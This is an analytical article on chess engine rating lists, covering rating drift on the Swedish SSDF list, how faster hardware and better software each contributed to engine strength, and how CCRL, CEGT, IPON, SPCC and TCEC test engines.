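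So Sonas was wrong about the trend. He was still partly right about the numbers, because a machine can be stronger than every human player and still have gained less against people than its list rating suggests. Three years of slowdown was also a short period to extrapolate from, especially after three years in which the gains had matched the list almost exactly.

### Level, spread and the rating of an unchanged program

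Drift means that a given rating number no longer stands for the same strength, and the Swedish list drifted in three different ways.

Drift in level moves all the machines' ratings together relative to human ratings. The learning effect that Karlsson mentioned is drift of this kind, at least if players improved equally against weak and strong machines. Every reduction from 1985 to 2000 addressed this kind of drift.

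Drift in a list's spread changes the distances between its ratings. In May 2000, shortly before the cut, a forum contributor called for lowering the list by about 200 points. Tomic (2000), in *How Should SSDF Recalibrate*, replied that this would solve the wrong problem. In his view, the top programs were rated too high and the bottom programs too low, so the list exaggerated the differences between them.

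Tomic's explanation was that the programs all played in much the same way. They were good at short-range tactics, relied on opening books, and were poor at long-term strategy. When two such programs meet, a small advantage in the one skill they share decides game after game. People differ in many skills, so an advantage in one can offset a deficit in another. He compared the difference to steps on a map. Two steps in the same direction take you two units from where you started, but the average distance is shorter if some steps can go sideways. Sonas's point about search depth describes the same mechanism in actual play.

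In 1995 the SSDF wrote that its list seemed to be "squeezed" as more games came in, with the difference between the top and bottom shrinking. It suspected a deficiency in Elo's system. Though this looks like the opposite of what Tomic found, both can be true. Tomic was comparing the list with human ratings and the SSDF was comparing it with its own earlier editions, so the list could be too wide and still be slowly getting narrower.

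The ratings of machines on the Swedish list moved closer together between April 1995, in the version Pribut reproduced, and July 2020. All 55 machines on the earlier list appear on the later one. The ten rated highest in 1995 lost 121 points on average, and the ten rated lowest lost 94. The cut made in 2000 lowered both groups by 100 points. Apart from that cut, the top ten fell by 21 points and the bottom ten rose by 6, so the gap between the two groups shrank from 445 points to 418, or by 6 percent.

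Most of the squeeze probably has an ordinary statistical cause. A new program at the top of a list is there partly because it is strong and partly because it was lucky in its first games. As it plays more games, the luck evens out and its rating tends to fall, while programs that start with bad luck tend to rise. MChess Pro 4 was second in April 1995, with a rating of 2418 after only 150 games. By 2020, after 578 games, its rating had fallen 161 points to 2257.

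The SSDF rejected the claim that new programs start too high. It had checked the 28 that joined the list between autumn 1991 and early 1994, and half had gained points. It conceded that most of the programs that lost points had high ratings, and called this pure chance. But early luck would make the highest ratings fall and the lowest rise, even when gains and losses balance over the whole group.

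The third kind of drift concerns a program that has not changed. Mephisto Polgar, a dedicated chess computer, had 2057 points after 94 games in 1989, with a margin of 57 either way. By 1995, after 1,693 games, it had 1973. The SSDF explained the 84-point drop by saying that the early rating happened to fall outside its margin. But the SSDF also lowered its whole list by about 70 points in 1989 and fixed the level again in 1991, so part of the drop may have come from those changes. In 2020 the machine had 1875, another 98 points lower, almost all of it from the later cut.

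A program's rating can change even when it plays no new games. The Baron 3.43 had played 680 games on the SSDF's faster computer by July 2020 and had played no more by December 2023, when Sandin published the last known list, but its rating fell from 3088 to 3076. Its score stayed at 26 percent, but its opponents kept playing, and their average rating, on which its own is based, dropped from 3272 to 3259.

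The same thing happened to twelve machines that had played no games between the 1995 and 2020 lists. The highest-rated, a version of MChess Pro, lost 106 points, and the lowest-rated, the Conchess Plymate Victoria, lost 95. Luck evening out over more games cannot explain these changes, since the machines' results were the same in both lists. Their ratings changed because their opponents' ratings had moved closer together.

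Ratings move more visibly at the top of the list because new programs arrive there and play each other. Between July 2020 and December 2023, Stockfish 11 fell from 3558 to 3529 and Stockfish 10 from 3525 to 3502, after both had played more games. Lc0 0.29.0 lost 24 points in a single update after some 300 more games. These changes are all within the printed margins. Shredder 7.04, which made news in 2003 by passing 2800, was at 2796 in the 2020 list.

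### What a constant correction can repair

Subtracting 100 points from every rating corrects an error in their overall level but leaves the gaps between programs unchanged, so any exaggeration in those gaps remains.

The cut also applied to the old machines, although Karlsson's concern was only with the best programs on the latest hardware. If the 337 games had rated the machines of 1991 correctly and the excess came from the spreading effect, the newest programs were now about right and Mephisto Polgar was 100 points too low. If people had instead learned to play computers, the cut was as right for the old machines as for the new ones. Testing a few old machines against people again in 2000 would have helped to decide between the two explanations, but the SSDF had been unable to play such games for years.

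To correct the spread of the ratings, Tomic suggested replacing the 400 in Elo's formula with a number between 200 and 300 for games between computers. With 250, a score of 76 percent would mean a gap of 125 points instead of 200, and every other gap in the list would shrink in the same proportion. Results against humans at both ends of the list could then determine the best value.

The evidence gives only a rough idea of that value. Suppose the 1991 machines were rated correctly at about 2100 and the programs of 2000, at about 2600 before the cut, were rated 100 points too high. The true gap was then 400 points instead of 500, which corresponds to a factor of 320. Sonas's figures suggest a factor of about 250, because computers gained 265 points against people from the first of his periods to the last, while the list would have risen by about 420 at 70 a year. Either factor would compress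 the list far more than the 6 percent narrowing caused by the extra games. Neither is reliable enough to justify recalculating the list, and the SSDF kept 400.

The rating of an unchanged program shifts between editions of the list. Taking all ratings from a single late edition, instead of copying the leader's rating from each year's list, avoids this problem, which resetting the level or rescaling the ratings does not fix. In the ratings printed at the time, Genius 3 in April 1995 (2439) and Stockfish 11 in July 2020 (3558) were 1,119 points apart, but in the 2020 list alone they are 1,245 apart. A graph of the yearly leaders' ratings also dips in 2000, although no program became weaker that year.

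### Ratings above 2800

The matches up to 2006 help relate ratings a little above 2800 to human strength. Kramnik had a FIDE rating of 2750 when he lost to Deep Fritz, and a score of 4 to 2 implies a lead of 120 points, which would put the program near 2870. With six games, the margin of error is about 150 points either way. Fritz 10, that year's edition of the program, has a compatible rating of 2845 in the 2020 list, though on a much slower computer than the one Kramnik faced.

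No comparable evidence exists above about 2900. Since Kramnik's defeat, grandmasters who play leading engines have usually had a head start, such as an extra pawn, and there is no agreed way to convert such games into ratings. Engines are certainly stronger than any person, but how much stronger in human rating points depends on whether, and by how much, machine-only games exaggerate the gaps.

Koroljow's games put the programs of the late 1990s at about 2542, and Lc0 finished 1,044 points above that. If each of those points were worth a full point on the human scale, Lc0 would be rated 3586 there. With the factor of 320 it would be about 3380, and with 250 about 3200. These estimates assume that the exaggeration stayed constant for more than twenty years, which nobody has checked.

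A match between a program and a top human player could largely settle how the Swedish list compares with human ratings. A player rated 2872, as Magnus Carlsen was when Berg tested the Elo formula, should score 13 percent against an opponent rated 3200, or 2.6 points in 20 games, and 1.6 percent against one rated 3586, or 0.3 points. Distinguishing a program rated 3586 from one rated 3486 would take at least 200 games, and the formula is least reliable when the program is rated so far above the human.

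## Faster machines and better programs

The Swedish list rates a program and its computer together, so its top rating may have risen because programmers wrote better engines or because the SSDF bought faster machines. At the end of 1984 the leader was the Novag Super Constellation, a dedicated chess computer with a 4 MHz processor, rated 1631. At the end of 2023 it was Lc0, running on a modern graphics card and rated 3586. Dividing the 1,955-point gain between the two causes requires knowing whether ratings remain comparable when the hardware changes, and how many points extra speed adds.

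### Crossing a hardware change

Suppose testers have rated a program at 2500 on their old computers and then buy faster ones. They install it on a new computer and play it against opponents on old computers whose ratings average 2500. If it scores 60 percent, its rating on the new computer is 2570. The program is now a linking program, with two entries 70 points apart. Engines that run only on the new computers can get ratings on the old scale by playing it. The rating software treats the two entries as separate players and calculates every rating from all the games at once, so nobody has to decide beforehand how many points the new computer adds.

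SSDF members tested five programs in their last list on both a four-core Intel Q6600 and an eight-core AMD Ryzen 1800X. The ratings below come from Sandin's post. The error margin for each gap is the square root of the sum of the squares of the two printed margins.

| Program | Q6600 (games) | Ryzen 1800X (games) | Gap | Margin of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arasan 23.4 | 3444 (400) | 3523 (240) | 79 | ±58 |
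| Pedone 3.1 | 3356 (340) | 3430 (320) | 74 | ±54 |
| The Baron 3.43 | 3018 (460) | 3076 (680) | 58 | ±44 |
| Chiron 5.01 | 3315 (400) | 3345 (480) | 30 | ±47 |
| The Baron 3.45 | 3053 (360) | 3081 (160) | 28 | ±74 |

The average gap is 54 points, with a margin of error of about 25 points either way if calculated from the printed margins, or about 30 if calculated from the scatter of the five gaps. The five gaps include values as far apart as 28 and 79, but they differ slightly less than chance alone would lead one to expect. The list is therefore no evidence that Arasan gained more from the Ryzen than Chiron did. The SSDF made the same point in 1995, when some people thought that certain programs gained more from speed than others. Such comparisons are noisy. For example, version 3.45 of The Baron was 35 points better than version 3.43 on the Q6600 but only 5 points better on the Ryzen,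 and Sandin wanted more games before drawing any conclusion from this.

The scatter of the five gaps would not reveal an error common to all of them. The Baron 3.45 played only against programs on Ryzens when it ran on the Ryzen, and only against programs on Q6600s when it ran on the Q6600, so its gap of 28 points must depend on games that other entries played between the two groups of computers. If luck in those games put the whole Ryzen group 20 points too high, every gap in the table would be 20 points too wide.

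Each change of computer adds its own error. The SSDF made six changes, moving from the 486 PCs of the early 1990s to Pentiums of 90 and 200 MHz, then to a 450 MHz processor, an Athlon 1200, the Q6600 and the Ryzen. If each link has a margin of 30 points and the errors are independent, the margin for all six is 30 × √6, or 73 points. Errors that always go in the same direction add up in full, so a bias of 10 points per change would total 60. An exaggerated spread, as Tomic suspected, would produce such a bias, because the faster machine always enters the list above the slower one. The chance error is probably smaller than 73, since the SSDF also matched new programs with much older ones, which bypassed some of the links. An error of this size hardly matters over four decades, but it can matter a lot for a single year, when the leading rating typically rose by about 50 points.

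### The jump of 2008

At the end of 2007 the highest rating on the Swedish list was 2935, for Rybka 2.3.1 on an Athlon 1200. A year later it was 3238, for Deep Rybka 3 on a Q6600. A new version of the leading engine had come out just as the SSDF changed computers, and the top rating rose by 303 points, as much as in six ordinary years.

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) tried to separate the effects of faster machines and better programs. The new computers had twice the clock speed, four cores instead of one, and a 64-bit operating system instead of a 32-bit one. According to Karlsson, the average program gained 120 points from the change. Presumably he meant programs that the SSDF had tested on both machines, since an old entry stays on its old computer. If Rybka also gained 120 points from the hardware, the other 183 points of its 303-point increase came from the new version.

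The leading ratings on CCRL and CEGT, which had not changed their hardware, also jumped when Rybka 3 appeared. Grace found that the jump on the Swedish list was roughly 120 points larger. Both the new program and the faster hardware therefore contributed to the Swedish jump, with the hardware accounting for about two fifths of it.

The estimate of 183 points for software is probably too high, however. On equivalent hardware, CCRL rated Rybka 4.1 only about 200 points above Rybka 1.1, the best engine of early 2006. If version 3 had brought 183 of those points, the versions before and after it would have added almost nothing, yet Grace's graph of the CCRL leaders shows another large jump for Rybka in 2006. Perhaps the gaps on the Swedish list were wider than CCRL's, or Deep Rybka, the edition for several processors, gained more than the average program from a four-core computer.

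Grace also considered how steady the other two lists were. CEGT's top engines all dropped by around 200 points at the start of 2012. The engines had not become weaker, so CEGT must have changed its method. Grace did not think the drop corrected a false jump in 2008, because three lists had jumped together. Hippke, in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), thought that the jump was an artifact of the Swedish list and that similar lists did not have it. By Grace's figures, that is true of about 120 of the 303 points. *Historic trends in chess AI* (AI Impacts, 2020) adopted Grace's explanation in its search for sudden jumps in the Swedish record.

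Even the 120-point gain was sudden only on the list. The SSDF had used the Athlon 1200 since at least 2005, while other chess players bought faster computers every year, so the list recorded years of gains from faster hardware all at once.

### What a doubling of speed is worth

In 1995 the SSDF reported that doubling a machine's clock speed raised its rating by about 70 points. Its members had found this in the mid-1980s by running the Constellation, the Plymate and other machines at different speeds, and it still seemed to hold for the much stronger PC programs of 1995.

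If each doubling of computer speed adds the same number of rating points, and speed doubles at regular intervals, ratings rise in a straight line. Prost (2012) explained the long rise of chess engines this way in *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society*. He relied on experiments by Ken Thompson, who found that his chess machine Belle gained about 200 points for each extra ply it searched (a ply is one move by one player). Each extra ply multiplies the number of positions to examine. David Levy and Monroe Newborn, who wrote several books on computer chess, estimated that searching one more ply takes six times the speed, which works out to 77 points per doubling. But Grace points out that Belle gained 200 points per ply only between ratings of about 1400 and 2000. Above that range, each extra ply added fewer points.

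The SSDF's own results also did not always fit its rule. In the same document, it put the difference between its slower and faster 486 PCs at 35 to 40 points, a figure it considered confirmed after its members tested Genius 1.0 and MChess Pro 3.12 on both. The slower machines ran at 25 to 33 MHz and the faster ones at 50 to 66 MHz, so doubling the clock speed had added only about half of the usual 70 points. A likely reason is that the 66 MHz processor doubled only its internal clock and still had to wait for memory that was no faster.

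The five linking programs of 2023 also gained less than the rule predicts. The Ryzen has 1.5 times the clock speed of the Q6600 and twice as many cores. If this makes it three times as fast, a gain of 54 points is 34 per doubling of speed. The newer processor almost certainly also does more work per clock cycle, which would make the figure lower still. Some of the shortfall comes from the cores, because splitting a chess search among several processors wastes some of the work. In CCRL's comparison of Rybka engines, doubling the number of processors gained only 30 to 60 points.

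Grace used that range to break down Karlsson's 120 points. Going from one core to four is two doublings, worth 60 to 120 points, and the change to 64 bits was worth about 30, which leaves 0 to 30 points for doubling the clock speed. She considered her numbers close to the folklore of computer chess forums, which gave 60 points for doubling processor speed and 40 for doubling the number of processors. But 60 is at least twice what her subtraction leaves for clock speed, so the breakdown is only rough.

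Stockfish's developers use a much larger value. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) estimated how much less computing each new version of Stockfish needs to play equally well. They converted a rating gain of ΔE points into a speed factor with the formula exp(ΔE/142.987), which makes a doubling of speed worth 142.987 × ln 2, or about 99 points. A major contributor to Stockfish had recommended the constant to them, and it agrees with the *Useful data* page of the project's wiki. That page lists a 1 percent gain in speed as worth 1.43 points in long games and 2.10 in short ones, or about 100 and 146 points per doubling, so a doubling is worth almost 50 percent more at the shorter thinking time.

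These values are so high mainly because Stockfish's testers play it against a slightly faster copy of itself, and Tomic's point about programs that play alike applies most strongly to copies. In Hippke's *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Stockfish 13 is 631 points above Stockfish 3 in the project's own tests but 379 above it on the CCRL list, where both had many different opponents. If gains from speed shrink in the same proportion, 99 points in self-play become about 60 on a list. The higher value may still be right for Erdil and colleagues' purpose, because the rating gains they converted also appear to come from Stockfish's own tests. However, the wiki recommends its simple rule only for speed gains of up to about 5 percent, and they applied the formula to a decade of improvement that they estimated at 55 percent a year.

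How much an engine gains from a doubling also depends on how fast it already is. Hippke played Stockfish 8 against a copy with half the thinking time, then that copy against one with half of its time, and so on through twelve halvings. The engine went from 17.5 million positions per move to 4,300, and its rating fell from 3302 to 1903. The first four halvings lowered the rating by an average of 24 points each, the next four by 101 and the last four by 225. This trend is far larger than the noise, but the results for single steps are unreliable. Three successive halvings in the middle lowered the rating by 108, 67 and 53 points, and Hippke played only 100 games for some steps and 1,000 for others. As with linked computers, an error in one step affects every rating further down.

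A gain of 70 points per doubling lies in the middle of this curve, and engines reach it at different speeds. Stockfish 8 fell below 70 points at about one million positions per move, while Houdini 3, an engine from 2013, fell below it only after four million. Hippke suggested that developers test at a few million positions per move, because they need thousands of quick games to judge each change, and that nobody tunes an engine for much lower speeds.

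### Does computing power explain 88 percent?

The most ambitious estimate comes from *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022), which covers chess programs from 1957, when Alex Bernstein's program played on an IBM 704, to 2019. The ratings come from games against people up to 2006 and from computer world championships after that. The paper measures computing power as the number of positions a program examines per second. A straight line fitted to 31 programs rises by 242 points for every tenfold increase in computing power, or 73 per doubling, close to the SSDF's 70. Deep Blue's designers had planned on slightly less, 200 points per tenfold increase.

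The line accounts for 88 percent of the variation in the ratings. Thompson and colleagues attributed that 88 percent to computing power and only the remaining 12 percent to everything else, including better algorithms. This does not follow, because software improved over the same six decades.

Suppose that each doubling of speed is worth a points, that better software adds s points a year, and that speed doubles g times a year. After t years the rating has risen by agt + st points, and speed has doubled gt times. In a plot of rating against doublings, the slope is therefore a + s/g, and the line attributes to speed whatever software contributed. Thompson and colleagues found that computing power in chess grew by 38 percent a year, so g is 0.47. Very different histories then lead to the same line:

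| Points per doubling (a) | Points a year from speed | Points a year from software (s) | Slope of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 33 | 1 | 73 |
| 50 | 23 | 11 | 73 |
| 35 | 16 | 18 | 73 |

The fit is equally good in all three cases. Only the few programs that were unusually fast or slow for their year, such as Deep Blue, could help to tell them apart. By a rule of thumb from Erdil and colleagues, a correlation of ρ between two causes multiplies the number of observations that help to separate them by 1 − ρ². In Thompson and colleagues' data, the calendar year accounts for 88 percent of the variation in the logarithm of computing power. If the year is used as a stand-in for software, 31 programs therefore separate the effects of software and computing power about as well as four programs would if the two were uncorrelated.

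Because two rising trends can correlate without a causal link, Thompson and colleagues repeated the analysis with changes from one observation to the next instead of levels. The gain dropped to 93 points per tenfold increase, or 28 per doubling, and the line accounted for only 3 percent of the variation. The standard error is 55 points, so the result is compatible with anything from about −15 to 200 points and does not show that speed matters little. The typical deviation from the line was 1,767 points, almost as much as the whole rise of the Swedish list. The test is also severe because, as they note, designers may need time to make full use of new hardware.

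Their main defence is that people have run the same system with more computing power and seen it improve, and would hardly have paid for ever larger machines otherwise. This is a good argument that speed helps, which nobody in computer chess doubts, but it cannot show how much of the 242 points is due to speed.

Another difficulty is that computing power is measured in positions per second, which depends on the program as well as the computer. More efficient code raises the number on the same processor, and a more careful evaluation lowers it. In their conclusion, Thompson and colleagues write that computing power, together with the algorithm changes needed to harness it, accounts for half or more of the improvement, which is a more cautious claim than a split of 88 to 12.

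Lists with constant hardware provide more direct evidence. Because CCRL scales its time limits to the processor, a rise on its lists comes from software. In the 2024 forum discussion *Progress over the last 18 years*, Banks put Stockfish 17 at 950 points above Spike 1.1 on CCRL's one-processor list. Over 18 years, this is about 53 points a year, as fast as the leaders of the Swedish list rose between 1985 and 2007 with the help of faster computers. Spike was not the strongest engine of 2006, so the best engines improved somewhat less. Still, such a gain is hard to reconcile with a software share of 12 percent.

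### Modern engines on old computers

Varying the hardware while keeping the program fixed separates the two causes more cleanly. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) estimated how well Stockfish 8, an engine without a neural network, would have played on the computers of the 1990s. He simulated slower computers by limiting the number of positions the engine could examine, and had it play about 10,000 matches against slower copies of itself and a series of older engines. He then worked out which older processors would have reached each speed. On a 100 MHz 486, released in 1994, Stockfish 8 would have been rated about 2850, level with Kasparov. Deep Blue, which had 480 special chess chips, beat Kasparov in 1997.

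Hippke estimated an error of perhaps 20 percent in the computing power and up to two years in the dates. He had kept the memory constant, which favours the old computers. In 2021 he repeated the exercise using measured positions per second instead of general processor speed ratings, and the date moved to 1997. Ordinary PC engines reached this level only around 2006, so better software was worth roughly ten years of hardware progress at that level of play.

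The date also depends on the thinking time. By Hippke's series of halvings, Stockfish 8 needs to search about 83,000 positions per move to reach a rating of 2850. At the SSDF's three minutes per move, that takes about 460 positions per second, which is below the 1,000 he lists for a 386 processor from 1989. At 22.5 seconds per move, the pace of the CCRL rating he started from, it takes about 3,700, which puts the date between 1989 and 1995, the year for which he lists a 75 MHz Pentium at 6,200. Hippke warned that his matching of speeds to years could be off by a factor of a few before 2000.

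Later engines need even less. The blog post *can phone beat magnus carlsen at chess* (2025) describes two 100-game matches between a greatly slowed Stockfish 17.1 and Stockfish 1.0. In the first, Stockfish 17.1 won 22 games, drew 28 and lost 50. It usually reached good positions but, when short of time, overlooked tactics only two to four moves deep. With twice the time, to simulate a computer that examines about 100 positions per second, it won 43, drew 33 and lost 24. These scores put it about 100 rating points below Stockfish 1.0 in the first match and 70 above in the second, so doubling the time at this speed added around 170 points. The blogger converted the results to ratings of about 2750 and 2900 and concluded that the engine becomes superhuman at around 100 positions per second. The conversion assumes that a given rating means the same strength for engines and humans. A user had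 reported that Stockfish 6 ran on a 386 at about 1,000 positions per second, although nobody has adapted the current version to such a machine.

Some kinds of engine perform less well on slow computers. Hippke found that Lc0, whose large neural network normally runs on a graphics card, reached a rating of 3000 on a 200 MHz Pentium, but that Stockfish 8 needed half as much computing to reach the same rating.

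### Old engines on new computers

Testing new software on old hardware gives an incomplete measure of software progress. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, offered up to 10,000 dollars for an experiment that would also test old software on new hardware. He wanted to know how quickly software improves when people invest in it, and he suspected that the usual measures mix improvements that help an engine on any computer with improvements designed for the much faster computers that have become available.

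Christiano's design compares an old engine and a new engine, each with the hardware of its time. In one match both engines run on the old hardware, and the experimenter reduces the new engine's computing until the two are equal. In the other both run on the new hardware, and the old engine gets more computing until it catches up. If the new engine needs only 1 percent of the old hardware's computing, software has become 100 times as efficient at the old level of play. If the old engine needs 10,000 times the new hardware's computing, the additional factor of 100 is adaptation to faster computers. Christiano also asked for realistic memory and wanted to exclude opening books and endgame tables, because these often contain the results of computing on large machines.

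As far as is known, nobody has yet reported both matches for a single pair of engines. Hippke first tried Rebel 6, a leading program of the mid-1990s, on a modern computer, and Stockfish won all 1,000 games. This puts the gap at about 1,130 points or more with 95 percent confidence, but gives no upper limit. On the Swedish SSDF list, Rebel 6 on a 90 MHz Pentium was 1,129 points behind Stockfish 13 on a modern PC, so the match does not show that Rebel gained anything from a faster processor. However, Rebel had only about two seconds per move in the match, compared with three minutes in the SSDF's tests, which offset much of the faster processor's advantage.

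He then chose two engines that were closer together, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. At each setting he ran about 100 rounds of very fast games of 30 seconds or less, without opening books. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much computing as Stockfish 13 to play equally well, with an uncertainty range of 30 to 35. Good home computers became about eight times as fast in those years, going from 10 to 78 million positions per second. With eight times the computing, Stockfish 3 gained 189 points.

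Hippke divided the 189 points by the gap between the two engines, which is 379 points on the CCRL list and 631 in self-play, and concluded that computing explains 30 to 50 percent of the progress and algorithms the rest. But both gaps come from tests on equal hardware, so they include only software gains, and the hardware gain has to be added to them. Computing then accounts for 189 of 568 points, or a third. The self-play gap gives 189 of 820, or 23 percent, but that gap is probably too large. The software gain was equivalent to five doublings of computing, a factor of 32. At 63 points each, the rate at which Stockfish 3 gained from the first three doublings, they come to 315 points, which is much closer to 379 than to 631. Counting doublings instead of points gives almost the same answer, since hardware contributed three and software five. All this applies to fast games. Hippke expected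 the result to hold for slower games but did not test it.

The share of progress credited to software depends on the level of play. Old engines use modern computers poorly, so software seems very important if the goal is modern strength. A smaller gain in efficiency is enough to explain how a new engine reaches an old engine's strength. Christiano wanted both matches for this reason, and a single percentage for hardware's contribution can be misleading.

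Only rough arithmetic is possible for the earlier decades. The leaders of the Swedish list gained about 50 points a year between 1985 and 2007. Thompson and colleagues' figure of 38 percent a year is equivalent to 0.47 doublings a year. If each doubling added 70 points, speed contributed 33 points a year, about two thirds of the total; if each added 40, it contributed 19, a little over a third. Grace estimated that hardware accounted for about half of all progress, and Sonas attributed 40 points out of 70 a year to it, so both estimates fall within this range. Home computers improved faster than the long-run average in the 1990s. In Hippke's benchmarks, Stockfish ran 127 times as fast on a Pentium III from 1999 as on the 386 from 1989, or 0.7 doublings a year. But the list was also rising faster by the end of that decade, by 70 points a year according to Sonas, so speed's share was again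 between 40 and 70 percent.

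## How CCRL, CEGT and other volunteer lists test engines

The SSDF rated a program much as its owner would use it, with its own opening book and a computer to itself. The volunteers who founded CCRL and CEGT in 2005 tried to rate the engine alone. In CCRL's tests, both opponents play from the same general book of at most 12 moves per side. Testers delete or switch off the engines' own books and turn off learning. An engine that cannot play without its own book cannot take part.

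Killer books therefore do not work on these lists, but a good book does not raise an engine's rating either. The SSDF rated Rebel 16.2 with Jeroen Noomen's book, but CCRL would test the engine without it.

CCRL lets its testers choose opponents. It normally limits a match to 30 games, or 60 for an interesting pair, because too many games between the same two engines can distort their ratings. Testers should avoid pairing engines more than about 400 points apart, the same limit the SSDF used. In *CCRL 40/40 and 40/4 lists tidied up* (2013), Norm Pollock pointed to 82 games between engines at least 500 points apart, but the collection had 458,023 games by then. CCRL generally tests stable versions that anyone can get and decides on private and beta versions case by case, so a dispute like the one over Fritz 5 could still arise.

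### Equal thinking time on unequal computers

CCRL's testers use whatever computers they own and adjust the thinking time, whereas the SSDF tested on a few standard types of computer. Kirill Kryukov, who wrote the scripts that produce CCRL's lists, explained the procedure on the CCRL forum in 2007, when the standard was 40 moves in 40 minutes on an AMD Athlon X2 4600+.

A tester with a different computer restarted it, put Crafty 19.17 in an empty folder, started the program's built-in benchmark and left the computer alone until it finished. Crafty wrote the elapsed time to a log file. The Athlon took 48 seconds, so the equivalent time for 40 moves, in minutes, was 40 × (elapsed seconds) / 48. For a computer that took 55 seconds, this gives 45.8 minutes, rounded to 46. Everyone had to use the same compiled copy of Crafty because another might run faster or slower.

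Forum members reported benchmark times for several other processors. The last column below follows from the formula.

| Computer | Benchmark (seconds) | Minutes for 40 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Core 2 Duo at 3.33 GHz | 28 | 23 |
| Core Duo | 38 | 32 |
| Athlon X2 4600+ (reference) | 48 | 40 |
| Pentium M at 2.0 GHz | 50 | 42 |
| Pentium 4 at 3.0 GHz | 68 | 57 |

The Pentium 4 took longer than the Pentium M although its clock ran 50 percent faster, so scaling by clock speed would have given the wrong times.

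The benchmark uses only one processor core, so engines that also use one core examine a comparable number of positions on every tester's computer. An engine that can use eight cores keeps the whole benefit of the extra cores, and CCRL marks its entry "8CPU".

Mistakes in the scaling matter less because both engines in a game run on the same computer, so if the time is 10 percent too long, it is too long for both. A bigger problem is an engine that happens to suit a particular processor. If it runs 20 percent faster there, relative to its opponents, than on the reference computer, it gains about a quarter of a doubling in speed, or 13 to 18 points at 50 to 70 points per doubling. Testing on several people's computers averages out some of these differences.

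CCRL later replaced Crafty with Stockfish 10, which came out in late 2018, and the Athlon with an Intel i7-4770K running at 3.5 GHz. The standard became 40 moves in 15 minutes, and the 40/40 list became the 40/15 list. If the i7 runs engines about 2.7 times as fast as the Athlon, they examine as many positions under the new standard as under the old one. That speedup is plausible, since the Core 2 Duo in the table was already 1.7 times as fast as the Athlon and the i7 is from 2013.

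The list now also includes games at 15 minutes plus 10 seconds per move. An engine gets the same total time under both rules in a 72-move game, and more time under the newer rule in a shorter game.

The new benchmark is also imperfect, because Stockfish 10 has no neural network and nearly all leading engines now use one. Banks notes that CCRL tests versions compiled for AVX2 wherever they exist. AVX2 is a set of processor instructions that speeds up the arithmetic in these networks. Two computers that run Stockfish 10 equally fast may therefore run a newer engine at different speeds.

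### Thinking on the opponent's time

Pondering means thinking on the opponent's time. The SSDF allowed it, which required two computers per game, but CCRL switches it off. One core can then run both engines in turn, so a tester can play twice as many games on the same equipment.

From 2009 to 2019 Ingo Bauer ran IPON, which the Chessprogramming wiki describes as the first pure engine list with pondering on. In *IPON ratings calculation*, Bauer argued that games without pondering were artificial, since people ponder when they play, and engines do so in computer championships and on chess servers. Adam Hair, a CCRL tester, replied in the same discussion that switching it off made a lot of sense for anyone maintaining several lists of 200 to 300 engines, and that the two kinds of testing gave much the same results. Bauer still believed the results differed, but admitted that the difference might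 be very small and hard to prove.

CEGT has run lists with and without pondering. In late 2023, Schüle reported ratings with pondering of 3513 for Seer 2.7.0, 3324 for Pawn 2.0 and 3378 for Texel 1.10. Their ratings in CEGT's fast list without pondering were 3500, 3325 and 3336. Only Texel's difference is clearly larger than the error margins, and the two lists also used different time controls. This supports Hair's view, at least for rating purposes.

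Bauer used no opening books. In *Shredder 11 rating*, which describes tests he ran before IPON, he started every match from 50 fixed positions and had each engine play both sides. The resulting 100 games per pair took about 25 hours at six minutes per side plus three seconds per move. When he later expanded IPON to 75 positions, he reported in *IPON will change* that practically all the engines stayed within their old error ranges.

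### Five lists compared

Two other testers avoid unequal computers by playing all their games on one type of machine. TCEC, the Top Chess Engine Championship, is a tournament that runs around the clock, one game at a time. Its rules from about 2018 gave every engine up to 43 cores of the same server, and engines with large neural networks ran on a separate server with graphics cards. Stefan Pohl (2026) runs the SPCC list on two identical notebooks, using openings that favour one side to reduce draws.

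| List | Time control | Pondering | Openings | Cores per engine | Rating software and anchor | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCRL | 40/15 or 15 min + 10 s; blitz 2 min + 1 s | Off | General books, up to 12 moves | 1 to 8 | Bayeselo; no named reference engine | 1,961,809 in the blitz list, May 2026 |
| CEGT | 10 min + 5 s in the "40/20" list | Off, with separate lists for pondering | — | 1 in the newest entries | Ordo; Deep Shredder 12 set at 2800 | 2,112,177 in the 40/20 list, March 2026 |
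| IPON | 6 min + 3 s in Bauer's earlier tests | On | 50, later 75, fixed positions | 1 | Bayeselo; Deep Shredder 12 set at 2800 | Mostly 3,000 to 9,000 per engine |
| SPCC | 30 min + 5 s for new Stockfish versions | Off | Openings that favour one side | 1 | Units called "Celo" | 3,000 per Stockfish test |
| TCEC | From 30 min + 10 s to 120 min + 15 s | Off | 50 openings in the final, each played twice | Up to 43, or graphics cards | Ordo; newcomers start with a CCRL rating | 100 in the final |

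Bayeselo and Ordo are programs that calculate all the ratings in a list from its games. TCEC treats all versions of an engine as a single player and includes every game since its first season, except those lost on time or by disconnection. A TCEC rating therefore averages over years of development and cannot show how much an engine has improved.

### The same engine in four lists

Reckless 0.9.0, one of the strongest engines of 2026, appears in four lists, each time on one processor.

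| List | Date | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| CCRL, Fischer Random Chess | September 2026 | 4101 ± 8 |
| CCRL, Chess324 | September 2026 | 3822 ± 5 |
| CCRL, blitz | May 2026 | 3766 ± 13 |
| CEGT, 40/20 | March 2026 | 3612 ± 11 |

In Fischer Random Chess, the pieces behind the pawns start in one of 960 arrangements. Chess324 leaves the kings and rooks on their usual squares and shuffles the rest. The highest and lowest of the four ratings are 489 points apart, which would mean an expected score of 94 percent if both came from the same pool.

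The rating gap between two engines also varies from list to list. Reckless led Clover 9.1 by 71 points in Fischer Random, 75 in Chess324 and 32 in ordinary blitz. It led Alexandria 9.0 by 56 points in Chess324 and 24 at CEGT. The gaps between these top engines were thus about twice as large in the shuffled games as in ordinary chess.

### Why a list had a leader at 4090

In December 2025 Torch v4, an engine from the website Chess.com, led CCRL's Fischer Random list. Banks, in *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (27th December)*, gave its rating as 4090, nine points ahead of Stockfish 17.1. Five months later the top rating in CCRL's blitz list was still only 3792, held by Stockfish on eight processors.

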